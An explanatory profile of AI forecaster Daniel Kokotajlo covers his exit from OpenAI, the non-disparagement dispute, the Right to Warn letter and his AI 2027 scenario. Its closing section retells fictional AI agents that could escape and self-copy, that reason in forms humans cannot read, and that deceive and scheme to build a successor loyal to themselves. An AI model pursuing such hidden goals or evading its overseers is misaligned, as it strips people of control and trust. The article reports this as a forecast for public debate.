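# Daniel Kokotajlo's public profile, 2024–2025: from leaving OpenAI to AI 2027

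## Early forecasts, OpenAI and the refusal to sign, 2021 to May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who worked as a governance researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2022 until April 2024. He trained in philosophy, and before OpenAI he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could go badly wrong. Few people outside that field had heard of him until May 2024, when news broke that he had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, even though he expected to lose a stake in the company worth far more than everything else his family owned. In 2025 he was the lead author of AI 2027, a story, with dates, of how AI might escape human control within a few years. His reputation as a forecaster began before both events, with a blog post.

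### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He thought this guarded against choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, as storytellers usually do.

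Because the story was so detailed, Kokotajlo expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. He invited anyone who later held the errors against him to produce their own 2021 forecast that was equally detailed and more accurate.

The post's most accurate predictions are about how people would use language models. For 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that making models bigger would no longer be "cool". Developers would instead make them run longer before answering, inside "bureaucracies", his term for programs that call a model many times, with one call leaving notes for the next or checking another's work. Developers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the programs "agent scaffolding", and most current AI agents depend on both. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had just asked what the obvious next step was with the technology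 of the day, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo's financial predictions were also fairly accurate. He predicted that in 2023 the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would earn that back within about a year. Collier counts this as right because OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023. Kokotajlo's entry for 2026 opens with the arrival of useful AI assistants, which is hard to dispute now.

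Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. He imagined that by 2026 AI-driven persuasion and censorship would have split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, with a coalition founded by Mormons running its own email client and payment processor. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he remains unsure how much covert influence goes on. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

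Jonny Spicer scored the post's predictions in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, and his yearly tallies add up to 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong, with five of the seven misses in 2024. That is a good score for something written in 2021, but the marking was rough. Spicer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. The marks also depend on the reviewer. Spicer put Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive in the post, while Collier put it among the things that did not happen.

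The post mattered later because hardly anyone else had a comparable record. Scott Alexander, a blogger and another co-author of AI 2027, began *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2025 announcement on Astral Codex Ten, by discussing it. "He got it all right," he wrote, then listed exceptions: the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, an AI mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of propaganda never arrived. Spicer's impression was that the technical predictions held up better than the social ones, and these misses fit that. So the post is decent evidence that Kokotajlo can predict the next few technical steps, but weaker evidence that he can predict how governments and the public will react to them.

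The 2021 post also stops just before the most dramatic part. In a later comment, Kokotajlo explained that his median AI timeline in 2021 (the date by which he gave a 50% chance) was about 2029, and that in his unfinished, unpublished draft for 2027, AI takes over. Readers who found the story plausible up to 2026 had therefore neither accepted nor tested the continuation he had in mind. When Collier asked how far the 2021 post should raise her trust in AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

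### Why he resigned

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. He wrote in a comment that his timelines had shortened since 2021, mostly because of public information rather than what he saw inside the company. He resigned in April 2024. On his LessWrong profile, which Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes, he gives the reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI."

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI describes it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and its stated mission is to build such systems for everyone's benefit. Kokotajlo's complaint was mainly about the future. He did not trust the company to act well when it built AGI, the point at which, by its own account, the most would depend on its conduct. While still at OpenAI, he had personally urged Sam Altman,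 the chief executive, to put more effort into guardrails and less into making the models smarter.

He gave much the same reason in an August 2024 letter to the governor of California about an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. The signatories wrote that they had joined the company to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems", as The Decoder reported. Neither statement mentions a particular incident, which makes them hard to check from outside, although his remaining confidentiality obligations, described below, would have kept him from giving much detail.

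Fortune (2024) mentioned Kokotajlo's resignation on 15 May, in an article about the departure of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The exit terms became news two days later.

### What the exit agreement contained

Technology companies often pay their staff partly in equity, a share of the company's ownership or profits that employees earn by staying. The podcaster Patrick McKenzie describes a common schedule in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*: employees earn nothing during the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest monthly over the next three years. Equity an employee has already earned is "vested", and people in the industry regard it much like salary already in their bank account.

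OpenAI's equity took the form of profit participation units. In 2024 the papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee began with a letter confirming the resignation. Anyone with vested units, the company wrote, had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The public copy has no name on it and may not be Kokotajlo's, but OpenAI staff described the rule to another leaver as "true for everyone". The release came with the letter, and its main terms were these:

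- Paragraph 1 is what the employee gets: the units that have already vested. There is no severance pay, and under paragraph 2 the employee accepts the units as the whole of the deal.
- In paragraph 6 the employee gives up legal claims against OpenAI, from unpaid bonuses to retaliation for whistleblowing, apart from claims that nobody can legally waive.
- Under paragraph 10 the employee must keep the terms secret "now and forever". A lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family may know them, and the employee is liable if any of these people talks.
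- Paragraph 14 is the ban on criticism. The employee promises to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" the company's reputation. There are exceptions for court orders and certain labour rights. There is no exception for true statements, and no end date.
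- Under paragraph 11, OpenAI can recover the equity and its legal costs if it establishes a breach.
- Under paragraph 24, the agreement is void unless the employee signs within seven days.

The promise in paragraph 14 is a non-disparagement agreement, which bars people from criticising a company even when the criticism is true or already public. An employee had 60 days to act to keep the units but only seven days to sign the document required to do so.

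Companies sometimes pay departing employees for their silence, usually with severance, which a well-paid AI researcher can turn down and find another job. OpenAI's departing employees stood to lose pay for work they had already done. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who broke the story for Vox, told McKenzie that equity made up the bulk of their compensation. Investors then valued the company at around $80 billion, so one person's units could be worth millions. Seven days gave employees little time to find a lawyer, and the secrecy clause made it hard to ask earlier leavers what they had done. Under paragraph 11, a person who signed and kept the units could still lose them for criticising OpenAI years later.

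### What Kokotajlo refused, and what it would have cost

Kokotajlo declined to sign the release, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He explained this in a LessWrong thread that another user, simeon_c, had started in the hope of raising money for him, writing, "I didn't take on any additional obligations when I left." In practice, he could publicly call OpenAI irresponsible but could not use confidential information to support the charge.

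In the thread he said he had wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He was not yet sure what he would want to say, was "a bit scared of media attention", and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

In the same thread, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When a reader asked what he meant, he clarified that it was 85% of a total that included the equity, so he was giving up more than five times what the family had left. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at about $2 million, without attributing the figure to anyone. Both figures are rough, because OpenAI was a private company whose units had no open market. Kokotajlo himself wrote that it was unclear how to value them.

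### Vox's reports and OpenAI's reversal

On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) described the agreement, which she had seen, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She named Kokotajlo as a former employee who had given up a large sum to avoid signing it, and reported that signatories could not even acknowledge that it existed. Paragraph 10 of the agreement covers only its "terms", but paragraph 12 lists "contract provisions" among OpenAI's secrets, so a cautious signatory would have said nothing about it.

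After publication, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" but said the company had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

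Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, made it harder to accept that Altman had not known about the clauses. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, and the head of personnel had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. The name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was on the release. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity, and the papers included several passages giving OpenAI wide power to take back vested units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge when he had signed them, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

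Only a year before the dispute, Altman had signed the founding papers of the entity through which OpenAI paid its staff. Chief executives sign many documents, and he may not have read every clause, so his claim not to have known could be true. But it needed a better explanation than he or the company gave.

Piper also found that after one former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units. The company wrote instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. These occasional sales, which OpenAI arranged for holders of its equity, were the only realistic way to turn units into cash. By excluding people from them, OpenAI could deny people the money and still truthfully say it had never cancelled anyone's units.

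On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former staff to say that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the clause from future exit papers. When Piper's second report appeared, OpenAI had not promised that everyone could sell their units.

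OpenAI did not cancel Kokotajlo's equity, though retellings often say he forfeited about $2 million. He accepted that loss when he left in April, and had good reason to expect it, given what the company was telling people in writing. The main evidence that the equity was not cancelled is the company's own memo. Piper's reporting, which documented threats but no cancellation, does not contradict it.

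His refusal was one of several things that made the terms public. Before the first Vox report, even well-connected LessWrong readers were guessing at them. One suggested in simeon_c's thread that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, which people normally lose by quitting, and later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Piper had heard rumours of a non-disparagement agreement for years, but learned about the threat to vested equity only when she began investigating in 2024. Much of her proof came from other former employees, who had refused to discuss the matter by phone and so had the company's position in emails. Others resisted too: Piper wrote that most departing employees gave in, but she also described what happened to those who "persisted".

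But he was the only person her first report named as having given something up by not signing, and he could say so openly because he had never agreed to the secrecy clause. Given the emails, the story would probably have come out without him, but it would have had only anonymous sources, at least at first, and OpenAI would have found it easier to wait out.

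## The Right to Warn letter, the TIME list and a new nonprofit

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The signatories wanted every company building advanced AI to let its staff speak about the risks.

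### What the letter asked for

The signatories argued that AI companies know a good deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies, they said, have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Because the companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They considered employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone but the company itself.

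Ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, a company that cuts a safety test short to meet a launch date may break no law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. They would neither make nor enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, and would not punish critics by interfering with vested economic benefits. OpenAI's exit agreement had done the first and threatened the second.
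2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also take their concerns to the public, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

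The commitment on confidential information is by far the most demanding, since it would sometimes excuse employees for breaking a contract. But the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one exists. A company could therefore narrow the exception by building a good channel for complaints. The signatories did not say who would judge whether a channel was adequate or had failed, and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree about that.

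Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI staff. Five former employees gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

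### The New York Times article

Kevin Roose wrote about the group the same day in a New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He introduced Kokotajlo as one of the group's organisers and quoted him more than anyone else. Kokotajlo told him that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI, which Roose defined as a program that can do anything a human can.

Roose also reported that Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or do it catastrophic harm. The article includes no reasoning for the 70% figure, and the only basis it gives for the 2027 forecast is his impression of how fast AI was improving. Roose added that Kokotajlo had once thought AGI might arrive in 2050. That estimate presumably dates from before 2021, when his median was already about 2029.

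In the article, Kokotajlo said that Altman had claimed to agree with his 2023 plea to "pivot to safety", but that little changed. In his resignation email he wrote, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." He said his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, a little less than the figure TIME later gave.

Most of this was opinion or private conversation. The one charge an outsider might check concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and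 it did nothing to stop a wider launch.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He told Roose that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

There was already some public evidence that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India. Fortune (2023) had found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India shared disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not authenticate the replies, but they resembled those that early users of the new Bing received three months later. The post supported what Kokotajlo had said about strange behaviour, but did not show which model produced it.

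In April 2026 Microsoft changed its answer and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had just reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft ran the test through Bing in 2022, without clearance from the joint safety board and against OpenAI's advice. They also reported that Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hilton told them that the matter had been "kind of completely ignored".

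So Kokotajlo seems to have been right about the model, and Microsoft's 2024 denial was wrong. Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam describes it, does not cover the missing approval. The evidence for that is the New Yorker's reporting, which draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, although Hilton, one of the people it quotes, had signed the letter with Kokotajlo.

### OpenAI's reply, and the objection that the charges were thin

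OpenAI told Roose that it was "proud of our track record" on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for staff, but did not address Bing. In a fuller response to Fox Business for *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*, the company agreed that governments should regulate AI and said it had been the first in the industry to ask for this. It also argued that the 92% of Fortune 500 companies using its products would not subscribe if the products were unsafe, and mentioned its new Safety and Security Committee.

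None of this quite met the signatories' requests. They could already complain to the company, so they wanted a channel that reached regulators and an independent organisation. The new committee was also internal. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) lists its members as Altman, three directors and five engineering executives. The point about customers is also weak, because a business can judge whether a chatbot is reliable today but has little way to judge whether its maker will handle AGI well.

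Platformer, a publication fairly sympathetic to the signatories, raised a more serious objection. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, since the Bing story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and Microsoft denied it. Platformer added that people who sign such letters rarely connect their general alarm to particular products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

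Platformer itself suggested one answer, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That is true of Kokotajlo, who still owed OpenAI confidentiality. The weakness of this defence is that readers in June 2024 could not tell whether the signatories were forbidden to say more or had nothing more to say.

The Bing episode has since strengthened the signatories' case a little. Kokotajlo made a specific claim, a large company flatly denied it, and the company did not correct itself for almost two years. The letter was about this kind of gap between what insiders and outsiders know. But a search engine insulting its users is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the episode is better evidence of weak safety procedures than of the dangers behind Kokotajlo's 70% estimate.

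### Counting the safety staff

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety but only about 16 were left. AGI safety is the work of making sure that a future AGI does not cause a catastrophe. Goldman reported this in *Exodus at OpenAI* and named eight of the people who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. They left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the "superalignment" team on controlling superintelligence and had resigned in May.

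Kokotajlo did not think the people who left had coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He also spoke of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what staff could publish.

OpenAI did not comment before the article appeared. In a statement the next day, it repeated the lines about its track record and rigorous debate that it had given Roose in June, and did not dispute the count. The count is only Kokotajlo's estimate, and he had left four months earlier. It depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, and it excludes the people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of existing products. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, and he acknowledged that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar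 work. Whatever the exact fraction, the named departures make it hard to doubt that OpenAI lost many senior safety researchers.

By then he was also arguing with OpenAI over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He and Saunders wrote to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". He told Goldman that the company's opposition was, in some sense, a betrayal of a 2022 plan for AI companies to test their models for long-term risks and promise in advance how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers would then use those promises as a template for regulation. Goldman noted that opponents of such laws included well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and feared that regulation would stifle innovation.

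### The TIME list

On 5 September 2024, TIME named Kokotajlo to its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Tharin Pillay, who wrote the entry, credited him with putting his freedom to speak before money, a choice that "fuelled a wider conversation about AI safety and corporate responsibility". Pillay also described the Right to Warn letter and reported Kokotajlo's fear that AGI would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it. Kokotajlo told him that "a sane civilization would not be proceeding" until people had a better idea of how to keep the technology safe.

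Pillay did not mention *What 2026 looks like*, so Kokotajlo was on the September 2024 list as a whistleblower, not as a forecaster. TIME (2024) explained that its editors had picked the names by interviewing their sources and consulting people on the previous year's list. A place on the list is therefore a sign of prominence, not an endorsement of his forecasts.

### Four proposals with a former opponent

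California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in late September. On 15 October, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. The article partly answered Platformer's complaint. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought the public could not sensibly decide whether or how to regulate AI without knowing what the companies were building.

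Ball and Kokotajlo began by proposing that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new ability in a model, without explaining how the model acquired it. The company could report through the federal government's AI Safety Institute and stay anonymous. Each company's own safety plan would define what counts as major. That makes the rule easy to accept, but a company with a vague plan would have little to disclose.

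They also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic had already done with Claude's constitution and OpenAI with ChatGPT's model spec. Users could then tell intended behaviour from faults, and outsiders could spot problems in the principles themselves. Citizens would also know what values companies were building into systems that might be used throughout the economy and government.

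Ball and Kokotajlo next proposed that companies publish "safety cases", reasoned arguments that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details. No regulator would have to approve a safety case, so a company with a poor one could carry on, but other scientists could see how poor it was. Finally, they recommended the whistleblower protections in the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point, because these covered employees who report extreme risks, not just violations of the law.

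In the June letter, Kokotajlo had asked companies to tolerate employees who disclosed information. Apart from the whistleblower protections, the new measures would have companies routinely disclose information themselves, so that the public would depend less on employees risking their careers. The measures would not have slowed the race he had called reckless, and they were modest enough for an opponent of SB 1047 to endorse.

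### The AI Futures Project

The October article identified Kokotajlo as executive director of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that later published AI 2027. The group was founded in 2024, not in 2025 as some accounts say. Its first tax return, available on Siviq, covers 2024 and gives that as the year of formation, and the article's byline shows that the group was using its present name by mid-October. Its legal name was originally Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc.

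Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo founded the nonprofit to write the promised sequel to *What 2026 looks like*. The tax return describes the planned work as a "holistic scenario forecast", which would go beyond trends in computing power and test scores to cover real-world uses, geopolitics and whether AI systems end up with the goals their makers intended. The forecast would draw on trend extrapolation, spreadsheets, conversations with experts, industry rumours and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario.

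The return lists five officers: Kokotajlo, the researchers Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer. An early team page of the AI Futures Project gives their backgrounds. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety, and Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, specialised in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. Vollmer had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo's former employer.

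The AI Futures Project was small. In 2024 it took in about $760,000, nearly all of it donations, and spent about $226,000, mostly on pay. It says its main funders now are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. AI companies did not fund the group, but it had a link to one through Vollmer, who also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an investment firm that had bought an early stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

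### What became of the letter's demands

OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared. The letter's other demands needed either more goodwill from the companies or a law. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, proposed such a law with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements had a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to alert the government.

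The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close the gap in whistleblower law that the signatories had identified. It would cover violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee, contractor or former employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to court if there was no decision within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No contract, including an exit agreement, could waive these rights.

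The bill is narrower than the letter because it protects people who go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers inside the company, but not people who go to the press or the public. It would not cover Kokotajlo's interview with Roose.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. His office later announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. But in June 2026 the referral was still the latest action on wtfvote.us' page for the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed only one cosponsor beyond the original five. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

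On 11 April 2025, about a week after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept a brief, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the brief made a similar accusation. The group also included Hilton, Saunders and Wainwright from the Right to Warn letter. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had advised the letter's signatories without charge, filed the brief for them.

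This time nobody was anonymous. Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic and still held much of his savings in OpenAI equity, wrote the harshest passage. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on that, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had.

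## AI 2027 and its press coverage in 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, written so that readers can later check the details. In the story, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and AI research that summer. By the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI, but a small committee holds most of the power.

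### Who wrote it and how

Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027 and worked on it with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean wrote the supplements on computing power and security. Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. The website credits him with "the fun parts of the story", and Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he could take no credit for the forecast.

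The team worked forward one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. Several times they reached an ending, threw the draft away and started again. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues for the legal publication Lawfare, Lifland said the writing began in January 2024. Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI then. Alexander says the project started the following summer.

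AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to forecast 2025 and 2026. From 2027 the forecast trends accelerate, because by then AI in the story is speeding up AI research. The team warned that this part was much less certain, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments, companies and AIs. Some of the people playing the US government had worked in it. More than 100 people commented on drafts. Five research supplements set out the reasoning on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the goals AIs might acquire, and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the supplements, which in his view turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the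 debate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the website that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. The race ending, which they wrote first, fits that goal because they chose the most plausible next event at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending by returning to the same starting point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore less a prediction than the best outcome they could make believable, and they said it relied on optimistic technical assumptions. They preferred slowing down to racing, but did not endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

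As well as accuracy, the team wanted to start a public conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Lifland told Frazier he hoped governments would invest more in understanding AI and preparing for emergencies.

### How AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 depends on a feedback loop. Lifland explained it to Frazier by breaking AI research into steps: picking an experiment, coding it, running it on expensive chips and interpreting the result. An AI that writes code faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer makes many more experiments practical and catches bugs that would otherwise waste a run. Better experiments produce better AI, which then takes over more of the research, including the choice of experiments.

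Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that produce a more capable model with the same computing power. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it measures the speed of the whole research process, not just coding.

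In AI 2027, the multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10 in June 2027, so OpenBrain, the fictional company at the centre of the story, makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress that month. The team rounds this to a year. Better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which still grows at its usual speed. Overall progress that month is therefore half of ten plus half of one, or 5.5 months. The team gives the figure as "about 5x".

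The table applies the same arithmetic to the other multipliers.

| Date in the story | Leading model | Multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress per month | Ordinary overall progress per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.5 months | 1.25 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 3 months | 2 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 10 months | 5.5 months |
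| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | about 2 years | about 1 year |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | about 4 years | about 2 years |

The multipliers are small compared with the workforce behind them. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the team considers equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because the copies still have to wait for chips to run their experiments and are not yet good at judging which are worthwhile. Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. A line of improvement that would take human researchers five years to exhaust would last about 18 days at a multiplier of 100.

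The team dated each milestone after automated coding by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it, then shortening that time to allow for help from AI. The dates are therefore very sensitive to the multipliers used for AI's speedup. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes about 50 months of algorithmic progress in September 2027. If the multiplier had stayed at 4, the same progress would have taken more than a year, and the government and the public would have had far longer to react.

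### From OpenBrain to Agent-4

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American company is ahead, leads its rivals by three to nine months. It builds the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research. In 2026 China's leader brings the country's AI companies together around a fictional firm, DeepCent. At the end of that year OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

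In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 that never stops training. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but does not find that it would try to. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, but Chinese spies already work there. In February they steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by copying them in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The US President orders cyberattacks on China in return, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

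Agent-3 arrives in March and fully automates coding. It no longer has to reason in written English and instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself. These lists can carry over a thousand times more information, but people cannot read them. Much of the later danger follows from this change. The team wrote that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

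By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute. Each night, while they sleep, the AIs make another week's worth of progress. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. In September it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Honesty was a small part of the training, and outside a few areas where people could check the answers, a convincing lie earned the same reward as the truth. As a result, Agent-4 cares about success and about advancing AI, and treats its makers' rules as a nuisance. Agent-3 was also misaligned but did not plot against anyone. Agent-4 knows its goals differ from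 OpenBrain's and plans to build a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4.

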